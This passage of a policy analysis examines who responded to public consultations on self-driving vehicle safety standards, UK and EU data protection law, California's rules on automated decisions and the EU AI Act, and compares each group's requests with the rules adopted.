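The third paper asked whether an automated vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average human driver.

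The commissions considered the last option, being safer than the average driver, the least demanding. The average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or disqualified, and they have far more than their share of crashes. If 90 of every 100 drivers each caused one crash per million miles and the other ten each caused 20, the average would be 2.9. A vehicle that caused two crashes per million miles would then be safer than average but twice as dangerous as a typical driver.

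Of the 89 respondents who answered, 22 chose the competent and careful driver as the standard, five chose the driver without a fault accident, and 24 chose the average driver. The other 38 rejected all three standards, some because they thought them too low and others because they thought nobody could measure them.

Developers and manufacturers mostly leaned towards the lower standard. Mobileye chose the average driver as the benchmark. The SMMT preferred a formula from an industry standard, "a positive risk balance while avoiding unreasonable risks", and warned that a higher initial standard would cause needless casualties. The developer Five AI argued that vehicles improve with experience on real roads, so a standard that keeps them off the roads also prevents the improvement, and that only a few companies could afford to prove they had met it. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers,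 which represents accident victims' lawyers, agreed with the industry that a stricter standard might inhibit innovation.

Most insurers who gave a view wanted a stricter standard. Direct Line Group argued that if human error causes 94% of serious crashes, accepting anything less than competent and careful driving would defeat the purpose. The figure does not quite show that, since careful drivers make errors too. Thatcham Research, the insurers' vehicle research centre, proposed comparing the automated vehicle with a competent human who has the best driver-assistance technology available, and AXA and Zurich supported it. Cycling UK said vehicles should never do anything that would cost a learner points in a driving test. Transport for London considered all three standards too low. It pointed out that 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in London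 in 2019, compared with 575 people in cars.

The two camps disagreed as much about how the public would react to fatal crashes as about values. If people will tolerate some deaths while the technology improves, early deployment at a modest safety standard probably saves lives, but if one horrifying crash can turn them against the vehicles, that standard could delay the benefits by years. DAC Beachcroft mentioned the emissions scandal's effect on confidence in diesel engines. The responses contained little evidence for either prediction.

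The Motorcycle Action Group feared that automated vehicles could be safer overall but more dangerous for motorcyclists, and the law firm BLM made the same point about vulnerable road users generally. A vehicle that rarely hits other cars but sometimes fails to detect a motorcycle could still meet a safety standard based on the average driver.

In the overview of their joint report, the commissions left the acceptable level of risk to ministers, calling it a political question, and recommended that the Secretary of State for Transport publish a standard. At a minimum, they said, automated vehicles should cause fewer deaths and injuries than human drivers in Britain and should not cause greater risks to identifiable groups of road users. Most respondents had agreed that a minister should decide whether a vehicle was safe enough, on the advice of a specialist regulator, although the SMMT wanted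 the minister's role to be a formality.

The government of the day then proposed the standard of a competent and careful driver as its "safety ambition". In the consultation, 56% of respondents supported this and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet this one. The UK Government described the ambition as part of the framework in the Automated Vehicles Bill, which it introduced in the House of Lords on 8 November 2023.

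The 2024 Act leaves the choice of safety standard partly open. It requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles that aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety in Great Britain through their use. Because the Act allows a standard equal to or higher than that of such drivers, both sides could continue the argument.

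In the 2025 call for evidence, some respondents said that a careful and competent driver was an unambitious model for a machine that never gets tired, and that the public would expect a step change. Others thought the standard realistic and warned that a higher one would bring longer checks, higher costs, fewer companies and slower deployment. The Department for Transport attributed these views to groups such as "a number of respondents", without giving names or, for the most part, totals. The commissions had named most of the people they quoted, so readers could see that the insurers and the manufacturers disagreed, but this has not been possible since 2025.

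Industry's main theme was alignment with the coming UNECE regulation on automated driving. Respondents asked for it under more than a dozen of the 39 questions, and where the department identifies them, they were from industry. They used this argument to oppose extra tests before approval, extra reporting afterwards and a separate principle on fairness. Having so many questions lets an organised respondent make the same point repeatedly.

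In June 2026 the department published its draft principles for consultation in a second document also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). It set the standard at "equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers" and gave its reasons for not going higher. Nobody had defined a higher standard, as industry respondents in particular had pointed out, and most of the behaviour that people associated with one also appeared on their lists of careful and competent driving. The draft UNECE regulation would require safety at least equivalent to a competent and careful driver's, so a stricter British rule might burden developers with additional requirements, delaying authorisation and the expected gains in safety.

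The alignment argument therefore considerably influenced officials, but manufacturers did not simply get the rule they wanted. In 2021 their association asked for a standard closer to the average driver, and the government chose the one that several insurers had preferred. By 2025 the industry was defending that standard against a stricter one. A manufacturer would therefore score poorly on preference attainment in the first consultation and well in the second, for the same clause. The responses may also have made little difference, since the government had announced the competent and careful driver as its ambition in 2022, and the international text uses almost the same words.

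The department also commissioned six workshops with members of the public, who moderately supported the "careful and competent driver" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it meant better than average. A study by DG Cities, a research and innovation consultancy, found that raising safety above that level could significantly increase public support for the vehicles. This finding supports the road-user groups' position, but the department mentioned the study without acting on it.

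The department relied on figures from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, for evidence of how the vehicles actually perform. Waymo's own peer-reviewed research found that its fleet had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. A separate study of insurance claims, using data that Waymo supplied, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The department warned that the results came from one operator in another country. They could also support a standard above the careful and competent driver, if a company can already do so much better than the average driver. But officials can hardly check the results against an independent source, because Waymo has the mileage records. This is close to what Wagner calls information capture, even if nobody intended it.

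A respondent and a workshop participant each suggested a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against one because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, collision records are incomplete in places, and crash figures only become available after a vehicle is on the road. HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle engineering company, made a similar point to the commissions in 2021, saying that nobody had been able to compare the accident rates of railways and canals before building the railways. Instead of a target, the draft lists ten principles about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

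Road-user groups gained most on how risk is distributed. In the call for evidence, 85% of the 59 people who answered the question wanted a principle on equality and fairness, and the draft has two that serve this purpose. One is that vehicles should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision. The other is that they should improve road safety for all, "avoiding any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The commissions had recommended a stricter standard of no greater risk to identifiable groups. If automated vehicles made motorcycling slightly more dangerous and all other road use much safer, they would fail the commissions' test, but a minister could argue that they passed the department's.

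The department rejected two other requests. About a quarter of respondents objected to its plan to leave out certain topics, and most of these objectors wanted a principle on cyber resilience or on explainability, meaning that people can find out why a vehicle acted as it did. The department decided that other parts of the regulatory system would deal with both. Parliament has to approve the final statement before it takes effect, and the government expects the whole framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

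### One change to the permit regulations

The permit consultation had a simpler result because the government had already drafted the regulations. These set out how long a permit lasts, how the holder renews it, and when the government can suspend it. After receiving 169 responses, the Department for Transport made one change, to the rules on sharing information.

Under the Act, anyone who receives information because of a permit condition commits an offence by passing it on, unless regulations allow it. The draft regulations listed six exceptions, including ones for bus timetables, police accident reports and evidence for courts, but none clearly covered practical instructions for rescuers. One respondent said that operators should tell the emergency services how to isolate a vehicle's power and where to cut it open, and that one service should be able to pass this on to another. Under the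 draft, a fire brigade that shared these instructions with neighbouring brigades might have broken the law. The department agreed to widen the rule so that emergency responders can receive information that is not strictly about safety incidents.

Emergency services sent seven of the 169 responses. They did not need many supporters, because they had identified a gap that the government had no reason to defend and could close in a few words.

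The government refused larger requests, including some from business. Insurers wanted permit holders to be required to share operational and incident data with them, as the commissions had recommended for the companies behind the vehicles. The government refused and told insurers to put the requirement in their policies. That is reasonable where an insurer can insist on its terms, but less so if a large operator can choose another insurer that demands less data. Technology developers, a taxi operator and others objected that the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency would review its own permit decisions, and suggested using courts, tribunals or an independent body instead. One developer pointed out that the commissions had recommended appeals to a tribunal. The government called internal review proportionate for early deployments and said it would learn from the pilots. On this question, 62%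 of respondents had agreed with the government.

Majorities supported the government's proposals on most of the questions, so it is hard to tell whether the responses had any effect. For instance, 52% agreed with a maximum permit of five years, which the regulations keep. Of the 36% who disagreed, many wanted a year or less because the technology changes so fast. Permits in the pilot phase will last only about 12 to 18 months, but the government had proposed short initial permits before it received any responses.

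Responses can also have an effect outside the regulations. Of the 140 people who answered a question about safety drivers, who sit in the vehicle ready to take over, 94% said they should undergo the same criminal record checks as taxi drivers. One respondent from the automated-mobility sector suggested requiring them to hold a private hire licence. The government adopted a very similar rule. During the pilots, safety drivers of taxi-like services must hold a taxi or private hire licence, which brings the checks with it. The government made this a condition of each permit, so it does not appear in the regulations. It will probably matter more to a company hiring drivers than the amendment about fire brigades.

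## Who answered the consultations on data protection law, and what changed?

Almost every organisation holds personal data, from banks to dental practices, so data protection rules affect companies that have little else in common and may want different things. The European Union, the United Kingdom and California have all consulted on such rules since 2009. Each had to decide, among other things, what an organisation owes people when a computer makes an important decision about them, such as whether to lend them money.

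### The General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out when organisations may use personal data and gives people rights over it, such as the right to see it and, in some cases, have it deleted. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012 to replace a 1995 directive, which member states had applied in different ways. The Parliament and the Council adopted the final text in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018.

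The Commission held two public consultations before it wrote the proposal and reported the number of responses in a memorandum attached to it. The first, in 2009, drew 168 responses. The second, from November 2010 to January 2011, drew 305, of which 220 came from private organisations, 54 from citizens and 31 from public authorities. The private organisations included both business associations and NGOs, and the Commission did not report them separately, so the business share cannot be compared with the shares for self-driving vehicles.

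The title of the 2009 consultation referred to "the fundamental right to the protection of personal data". That right is in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became legally binding while the consultation was open. The title helped to frame the debate, because companies that wanted lighter rules could hardly oppose the right itself and had to argue that particular duties cost too much or would not work.

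*Shifting battlegrounds* (2026) examines what firms wrote in two GDPR consultations. It covers all the lobby documents, obtained through a freedom of information request, and analyses them with a structural topic model, a statistical method that identifies topics by grouping words that tend to occur together. Firms first tried to influence what the law would include and leave out. In the later phase, they engaged with the more specific interests of other groups. The topics show what firms cared about, but not whether officials agreed with them.

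### Matching amendments to lobbyists' papers

Lobbying intensified when the proposal reached the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) can propose amendments. Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, called it the most aggressive lobbying she had ever seen, according to EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups.

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, noticed that some amendments closely resembled papers by Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and the European Banking Federation. When he spoke to MEPs, several did not remember their own amendments, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*. Agence Europe reported that a website called LobbyPlag went online on 11 February 2013 to show the similarities.

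The method works because lobbyists' position papers often use the same format as MEPs' amendments, with the draft law's text beside the proposed wording. LobbyPlag compared the two and published the passages that matched. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have since compared lobbying positions with the Commission's 2025 proposal to simplify its digital laws, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2026).

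A match is strong evidence of copying when an MEP and a lobbyist propose the same forty-word sentence, but weak evidence when both simply delete the word "explicit", which two people could easily do independently. The method also misses cases where an MEP puts a lobbyist's idea into different words.

LobbyPlag found 64 cases in which amendments contained text identical to lobbyists' memos, according to The Daily Dot. In one memo, the Chamber of Commerce recommended lower fines. Hastings (2013), in *Lobbyists' demands were 'copied into law by MEPs'*, reported that campaigners accused three British MEPs of copying between 22% and 25% of their amendments. Members of the European Internet Foundation, which links MEPs with technology companies, proposed most of the industry amendments, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Crowdsourced lobby exposé shows Internet giants have footprints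 on our data privacy* (2013). Amazon and eBay were also members.

The 64 matches are few beside the nearly 4,000 amendments that MEPs eventually proposed, but they were counted before the committee in charge of the law had published its own amendments. The figures for individual MEPs are more informative, because a legislator who takes a quarter of their amendments from companies relies heavily on those companies.

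In *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, the academic Horten (2013) called this reading of the amendments rather simplistic, noting that all lobbyists know how to propose amendments and that many are lawyers, who may draft them better than MEPs can. An MEP who already agreed with a company might sensibly borrow its wording. Copying therefore proves that an MEP used a lobbyist's text, but not that the lobbyist changed the MEP's mind. Techdirt's *How Lobbyists' Changes To EU Data Protection Regulation Were Copied Word-For-Word* welcomed the project because it could trace the influence of lobbyists "of all persuasions", but added that companies like Amazon and eBay could spend far more on lobbying than citizens' rights groups.

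An amendment copied from lobbyists also has to pass several votes to become law. EDRi found text by Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce in an opinion adopted by the Parliament's consumer committee, but that committee only advised the civil liberties committee, which was in charge of the law. In March 2014 the whole Parliament voted 621 to 10 for a text stricter than the Commission's on several points.

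### What business and privacy groups got

Business lobbyists broadly wanted lower fines, more time to report data breaches, fewer compulsory appointments of data protection officers and a looser definition of consent. Privacy groups wanted the opposite. The table shows how these four issues were handled at the main stages of the law. It gives fines as shares of a company's worldwide annual turnover, though the regulation also sets amounts in euros.

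| Issue | Commission's draft, 2012 | Parliament's text, 2014 | Final regulation, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fine | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| Reporting a breach to the regulator | Within 24 hours where feasible | Without undue delay | Within 72 hours where feasible, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
| Companies that must appoint a data protection officer | Mainly those with 250 or more employees | Mainly those handling data on more than 5,000 people a year | Those whose core work involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data |
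| Consent | Explicit | Explicit | Unambiguous, and explicit for sensitive data |

The final text was closer than the Commission's draft to what business wanted on breaches, data protection officers and consent, but further away on fines, which doubled. Business lost on almost every point compared with the 1995 directive, which set no EU-wide fines and did not require companies in general to report breaches or appoint an officer. The regulation kept the directive's word "unambiguous" for consent but added that silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. A preference attainment score for business would therefore be three out of four measured from the draft and close to zero measured from the directive.

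Businesses also disagreed with one another. Atikcan and Chalmers (2019), in *Choosing lobbying sides*, found that a group's main economic sector most influenced which side it took on the GDPR. Firms in finance and retail faced unusual costs and had reason to oppose it, but a large and varied group of firms with more lobbying power supported it. One plausible reason is that it would replace many national rules with a single European one.

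LobbyPlag became famous for naming Amazon, eBay and the European Banking Federation, which all come from retail or finance. The project therefore covered the sectors most likely to object and was a poor guide to what business as a whole wanted. Ruohonen (2019) studied the organisations that lobbied on the GDPR and found that the business groups were better connected than the NGOs. Many of the business groups were based in the United States, while the NGOs were mostly European.

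*Regulating the European Data‐Driven Economy* (Laurer and Seidl, 2021) traces the process and gives two reasons why the law was strict even though business had more money and better connections than privacy groups. Existing data protection law had strengthened the Commission officials who favoured strict rules, and they shaped the proposal. Then, in June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence, which changed the debate and helped prevent the law from being weakened.

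If they are right, the responses to the consultations explain little of the final text. The Snowden revelations came more than two years after the last consultation closed, so no respondent could have mentioned them. The timing of the Parliament's vote fits this account, as MEPs who were tabling amendments from company papers in early 2013 voted for a stricter text a year later. Atikcan and Chalmers's result does not contradict it, since public anger would have made it harder for finance and retail to persuade MEPs and easier for other firms to accept the law.

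### Britain's "new direction"

The GDPR stayed in British law when the UK left the EU. In September 2021 the government consulted on loosening it, in a paper called "Data: a new direction". This time the framing favoured business. One chapter was titled "Reducing barriers to responsible innovation" and another's title began "Reducing burdens on businesses". The Open Data Institute, a non-profit, noted that an economic analysis published with the proposals justified them by their expected effects, particularly on businesses.

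The consultation ran for ten weeks and received 2,924 responses, nearly ten times as many as the Commission's second consultation. The government said they came from the data protection regulator, from overseas and from a cross-section of the UK's economy and society, according to *Government publishes response to its consultation on reforms to UK's data protection*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. That cross-section could be almost any mix of companies, campaigners and citizens. A minister told Parliament that officials also held more than 40 roundtables with academics, technology and industry bodies, and consumer groups, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*.

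The government published its decisions in June 2022. TIGA, the video games trade body, which had responded to the consultation, counted 30 headings of proposals in its summary, *Government responds to Data* (2022). The table shows what happened to five of them in 2022 and in the Data (Use and Access) Act, which Parliament passed in June 2025.

| Proposal in 2021 | Decision in 2022 | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |
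|---|---|---|
| End the special rule on fully automated decisions | Dropped | Loosens the rule but keeps safeguards |
| Let organisations charge a fee when people ask to see their data | Dropped | No fee |
| End the duty to appoint a data protection officer | Kept | Duty remains |
| Let websites measure their audiences without asking for consent | Kept | Adopted, with conditions |
| Define scientific research in law | Kept | Adopted, including commercial research |

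The responses probably influenced the rules on automated decisions. Under the GDPR, an organisation may not let a computer alone make a decision that seriously affects someone unless the person consents, a contract requires it or a law allows it. The consultation asked whether to abolish this rule, as a government taskforce on innovation had recommended. Most respondents objected, calling human review an important safeguard, and the government dropped the idea. It also dropped the fee, which most respondents had opposed because it would deter people on low incomes.

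Respondents wanted to keep the old rule, but the 2025 Act narrowed it. The general restriction now applies only to automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other data, an organisation may automate important decisions if it tells people, lets them challenge the result and gives them access to a human. A lender that uses no sensitive data can therefore refuse a loan by computer without meeting one of the old exceptions. The applicant can still ask for a person to review the refusal, which is the right respondents had defended most strongly.

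Most respondents opposed ending the duty to appoint a data protection officer, and many feared that organisations would lose expertise and independence. The government went ahead anyway, and its bill replaced the officer with a "senior responsible individual". That bill failed when the 2024 general election ended the parliamentary session. The new Labour government then introduced its own bill without that change, so three years after the consultation, respondents got what they had asked for. This outcome can't be attributed to their responses, because the government had changed.

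The need to keep data flowing from the EU may also explain the cautious parts of the British reform. The EU lets personal data flow freely to the UK only while it judges British protection to be essentially equivalent to its own. A British company with European customers could lose more from a break in that flow than it would save in paperwork, so the government could have rejected the boldest proposals even if nobody had objected to them. The government reported that responses supported its plans for audience measurement and research, but it had proposed those changes before anyone responded.

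### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights over their personal data. In 2020, voters approved a ballot measure that strengthened the act and created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write the detailed rules. These include rules on automated decision-making technology, such as software that rejects job applicants. The agency took preliminary comments in early 2023 and held three public sessions in May 2024, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. It published its formal draft on 22 November 2024.

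The comment period was meant to last 45 days, but the agency extended it to 19 February 2025 because of the Los Angeles wildfires. It narrowed the draft in May, took comments on the new text until 2 June and adopted it on 24 July without further substantive changes. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies have until 1 January 2027 to comply with those on automated decisions.

Businesses, unions, advocacy groups and individuals all commented on the California Privacy Protection Agency's draft rules. In a January 2025 letter, a group of business associations and chambers of commerce urged the agency to withdraw the draft and work with the governor and legislature on cheaper rules (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the draft conflicted with existing rights and exemptions in the law. The U.S. Chamber of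 Commerce called the later version an undue burden on commerce between states and cited California's own estimate of $1.2 billion in direct costs.

On the other side, TechEquity Action's *Comment to the CPPA Board* (2025), signed with the People's Tech Project, asked for protection in work, housing and healthcare. In an email included in another set of comments (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025), a private citizen told the agency that the rules should reflect the needs of ordinary people and not "Big Tech's appetite for profiting from our personal info".

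In the second comment round, 41 organisations and 11 individuals, most of them academics, signed one letter, EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment, Cybersecurity* (2025). The signatories included unions for nurses, teachers, drivers and screenwriters. The National Law Review reported 70 commenters and more than 575 pages of comments for that round, and described the comments as sharply divided.

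The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) gives a reason for each change to the November draft. The table lists some of the most important changes.

| Provision | Draft of November 2024 | Adopted rules | Agency's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Replaces or substantially facilitates human decisions | Makes decisions without human involvement | Comments asking for alignment with other laws |
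| Decisions covered | Included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods | Removed these and excluded advertising | Simpler for business |
| Assigning work | Employees and independent contractors | Employees only | Simpler for business |
| Telling people after an adverse decision | Required | Removed | Fewer notices |
| Sending summaries of risk assessments to the agency | Required | Removed | Comments on time and resources |
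| Deadline for the automated decision rules | No separate date | 1 January 2027 | Comments asking for more time |

The California Privacy Protection Agency made the link between comments and changes explicit, whereas in most consultations readers have to guess at it. The agency also numbered the comments, and its *FSOR Appendix B* puts each summary beside the numbers of the relevant comments and the agency's reply. Readers can therefore look up who asked for what, which they can't do with the British government's 2022 response.

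The definition of the technology is the clearest case. According to *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that companies help to fund, asked the agency to clarify "substantially facilitate" and concentrate on the riskiest uses. The agency went further and removed the phrase. It said that commenters had recommended a narrower definition closer to those used elsewhere, and compared its new list of decisions with the GDPR and Colorado's privacy law.

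Businesses did not get everything they requested. Commenters wanted the agency to accept a company's use of a recognised cybersecurity framework as proof that the company complied with the audit rules. The agency refused, because using a framework is not the same as having an independent audit, but it let companies reuse earlier audit work that met the rules. Some changes helped consumers. As commenters had suggested, companies must now explain how they will decide a case if someone opts out of the automated process.

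In second-round comments on the May revision (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025), the Entertainment Software Association, which represents video game companies, thanked the agency for "significant improvements" and asked for more. The unions and advocacy groups objected that the agency had adopted none of the recommendations in their letter of 9 January. Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, also warned that fewer Californians would learn how companies used their data in important decisions.

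The unions' strongest objection was that an employer could escape the rules by deciding that its software did not replace human judgement. They said that even a little human involvement would be enough to avoid them, which overstates the case because the adopted rule counts a person as involved only if they understand the output, review other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. But workers may never hear about a system that their employer thinks is exempt, and so cannot challenge the employer's view. The agency also removed the notice after an adverse decision, so a warehouse worker dismissed by software would have to suspect that software made the decision before asking about it.

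The agency estimated that only 10% of the businesses subject to the privacy law, or 5,233 firms, would have to follow the rules on automated decisions. Its estimate of the ten-year cost of all the regulations fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. Lobbying does not account for the whole reduction, because part of it came from correcting an assumption about the work that companies already do on cybersecurity. Cybersecurity audits make up 71% of the remaining cost. The automated decision rules, whose debate drew the most attention from workers' groups, make up 9%.

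According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, the agency said it had narrowed the rules to simplify them and reduce business costs. The agency cited simplification for dozens of changes, including many that it did not attribute to any comment. Businesses had been making the same argument since January, so the agency may have accepted their general argument even where it named no particular request.

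The comments were also only one source of pressure on the board. When it adopted the rules, CalChamber (2025) complained that it had ignored public comments and the suggestions that Governor Gavin Newsom and about two dozen legislators had made that spring. The complaint is fair for the last round, which produced no substantive changes, but not really for the May draft, which had already granted much of what business wanted. The unions blamed what they understood to be "an intense campaign to influence the direction of the regulations".

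The first comment period closed in February, and the narrower draft appeared in May. The politicians intervened on the same subject in the spring, pushing in the direction the business associations had urged in January. The docket can show that the agency accepted business arguments, but not whether it would have done so without the governor's intervention.

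## Who answered the European consultations on artificial intelligence, and what changed?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The European Commission asked for views on the general options in 2020, on a draft law in 2021, on the meaning of the adopted text from late 2024, and on ways to simplify it in the autumn of 2025. Unlike the California agency, the Commission did not publish a reason for each change with the numbers of the relevant comments. Judging what the responses achieved therefore requires comparing what each group asked for with the law that followed.

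### The White Paper of 2020

The Commission first consulted on a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options before officials draft a law. The consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June 2020 and drew 1,216 contributions, or 1,215 by the Commission's count. The memorandum attached to the 2021 proposal lists 406 individuals, 352 companies and business associations, 160 civil society organisations (including trade unions), 152 academic institutions, 73 public authorities and 72 others. Business sent 29% of all responses and 44% of those not from individuals. The second figure is close to the 46% in the American request on open-weight models and the 47% in the Commission's call for evidence on better regulation.

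*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) examines what the organisations wanted. It excludes 460 responses that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Of the 505 organisations left, 40% were businesses, 22% NGOs, 17% academic institutions and 22% others, such as public authorities and trade unions. The Commission counted 809 organisations, so at least 185 of the unidentified responses must have come from organisations whose views are missing from the study.

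Tallberg and colleagues built two scales from the questionnaire, each the average of six answers between 1 ("not important at all") and 5 ("very important"). The first measures concern that AI might, for example, endanger safety, discriminate or act in ways nobody can explain. The second measures how strict respondents wanted the rules to be, using questions about mandatory requirements such as those for training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The table gives the average scores that their statistical models predict for each group.

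| Group | Concern about AI | Strictness of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others | 4.57 | 4.76 |

In 2020, businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted laxer rules, but they did not oppose regulation outright. Every group was much closer to the strict end of the scale than to the lax end.

Some of this agreement carried little commercial risk for companies. The White Paper proposed the requirements for high-risk uses of AI, so a company that expected its products to fall outside that category could call the requirements very important without expecting to have to meet them. Respondents also rated each requirement separately, without weighing it against the expense of meeting it. The consultation's wording may also have raised the scores for concern. Thales, a French aerospace company, complained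 that the consultation focused more on worries about AI than on its benefits.

About a quarter of the businesses were technology companies. They scored roughly 0.4 points lower on concern than other businesses, although that estimate is uncertain. Both groups wanted similarly strict rules (4.06 for technology companies and 4.22 for the others).

The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger AI industry, which Tallberg and colleagues measured by indicators such as start-ups and investment. Between the weakest and the strongest national industry, the predicted score for business fell from about 4.1 to 3.8 on concern and from 4.4 to 4.1 on strictness. They had expected this because companies in such countries stand to gain most from a single European market for AI, while NGOs and unions there have seen more of the technology's problems. The difference is modest,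 but if the same pattern holds in national lobbying, the governments with the largest AI industries also hear the most divided advice.

### Small firms and large ones

The averages hide some sharp disagreements on individual questions. The answers in the table come from the European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020). A dash means the text gives no figure for that group.

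| Position | All | Citizens | Civil society | Academia | All business | Small and medium firms | Large companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a need for a new law | 42% | 56% | 46% | – | 19% | 41% | 11% |
| New requirements should apply only to high-risk uses | 43% | 39% | – | – | 55% | 53% | 63% |
| Ban remote biometric identification in public spaces | 28% | 55% | 29% | 15% | 4% | – | – |
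| Revise EU product liability law | 61% | – | 74% | 65% | 38% | 62% | 32% |

Small and medium firms' views on a new law and on liability were much closer to those of civil society than to those of large companies. This may be because small firms buy AI more often than they make it, so they would benefit if suppliers had to test their products and pay for any harm. Large companies did not want to keep things exactly as they were, either. Only 3% of all respondents thought existing law was fully sufficient, and the most common view among businesses was that it might have some gaps.

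Support for a ban on remote biometric identification, which means picking individuals out of a crowd by their face, gait or voice, came mainly from private citizens. Based on each group's percentage and number of respondents, only about 12% of organisations wanted a ban, compared with 28% of all respondents. An official could honestly have described the ban as a popular demand by citing the overall figure, or as a marginal one by citing the figure for organisations.

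### From the White Paper to the AI Act

The Commission proposed the law in April 2021. The Parliament and the Council amended it, and the final text appeared in July 2024. The table tracks three provisions on which the groups had disagreed.

| Issue | White Paper, 2020 | Proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk category | Risky uses in risky sectors, plus exceptional cases such as recruitment | Safety-related products, and a list of uses in eight areas | The same, minus listed systems that pose no significant risk |
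| Biometric identification in public | Left open for debate | Ban on live use by police, with three exceptions | Ban and exceptions kept, with tighter conditions |
| Checks before sale | Independent testing envisaged | Self-assessment for most listed uses | Self-assessment for most listed uses |

Businesses, academics and civil society groups all criticised the high-risk category in 2020. Businesses said the definition was unclear and objected to treating recruitment as high-risk in all cases. Academics and civil society groups thought a division into high and low risk was too crude. Many civil society groups wanted more levels of risk and outright bans on some uses, and said government use of AI, for example in courts and migration control, was especially dangerous. Only 449 of the 1,215 respondents answered the question on the White Paper's definition, and 59% of them supported it, which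 is less than a quarter of all respondents.

The 2021 proposal gave something to each side. Companies got a list of high-risk uses they could check their systems against, and most AI systems stayed outside the compulsory requirements. Civil society got a category of banned uses, and the high-risk list included policing, migration and the courts. Recruitment stayed on that list despite the objections.

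The Parliament and the Council then added an exemption for listed systems that do not pose a significant risk, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task. The company decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and cannot exempt systems that profile people. California's rules on automated decisions raised the same difficulty.

Civil society groups had also repeatedly asked for a compulsory assessment of every AI application's effects on fundamental rights. The Commission's proposal did not include one. The final Act requires it for few applications, mainly high-risk systems that public bodies use, along with systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance.

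On biometric identification, the outcome was closest to what public authorities and academics had wanted. 58% of public authorities favoured specific EU rules before anyone used the technology in public spaces, and only 4% favoured a ban. The proposal banned live identification by police except when they are searching for victims, preventing an imminent threat or looking for suspects in serious crimes. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to remove the exceptions, roughly what citizens had asked for, but the member states insisted on keeping them. Under the final text, police must obtain prior authorisation except in urgent cases. The text also adds bans on scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases and on reading emotions at work and in schools.

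The rule on checks before sale is probably the best evidence that business influenced the proposal. The White Paper had envisaged independent testing of high-risk systems. Businesses said they preferred to assess their own products, while civil society groups wanted independent bodies involved. A year later the Commission proposed self-assessment for almost all the listed uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and education. An outside body checks biometric systems only if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices still goes through the outside checks that already applied to those products.

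The Commission's stated reason was unrelated to lobbying. Because the sector was new and few people yet knew how to audit AI, it said, companies' own checks combined with strong enforcement afterwards would be a reasonable start. The survey results could also be read in more than one way. While 62% of respondents supported a mixture of checks before and after sale, 28% specifically chose external assessment and 21% self-assessment. Self-assessment followed by inspections is consistent with what the 62% supported, even though more respondents chose external assessment than self-assessment.

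In 2024 the EU revised its product liability law to cover software, including AI, as 61% of respondents had wanted. But in 2025 the Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier for victims to sue under national law. Large companies and business associations had been sceptical of new liability rules since 2020, when one technology trade body warned that strict liability would discourage innovation.

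The 2021 proposal drew about 300 submissions, a quarter of the number for the White Paper. Responses to British consultations on self-driving vehicles had fallen similarly after the first paper. Some of the most disputed parts of the Act were not in the proposal. The Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than a year after comments on the proposal had closed, so respondents could not have commented on the release, which changed the debate. Respondents to the GDPR consultations likewise could not have commented on the Snowden revelations.

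In 2020, companies told the Commission that they supported requirements for a limited set of high-risk uses. The text that the Parliament adopted in June 2023 also covered the general-purpose models that many of them were starting to build into their products. Companies had by then become more critical, and that month about 150 executives warned in an open letter that the law would harm Europe's competitiveness.

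### What counts as AI, and what is banned

The Act's definition of AI refers to systems that work with some "autonomy" and may show "adaptiveness", and the Act bans practices such as "social scoring". Companies needed to know what these terms meant before the bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The Commission consulted on guidelines about the definition and the prohibited practices from 13 November to 11 December 2024.

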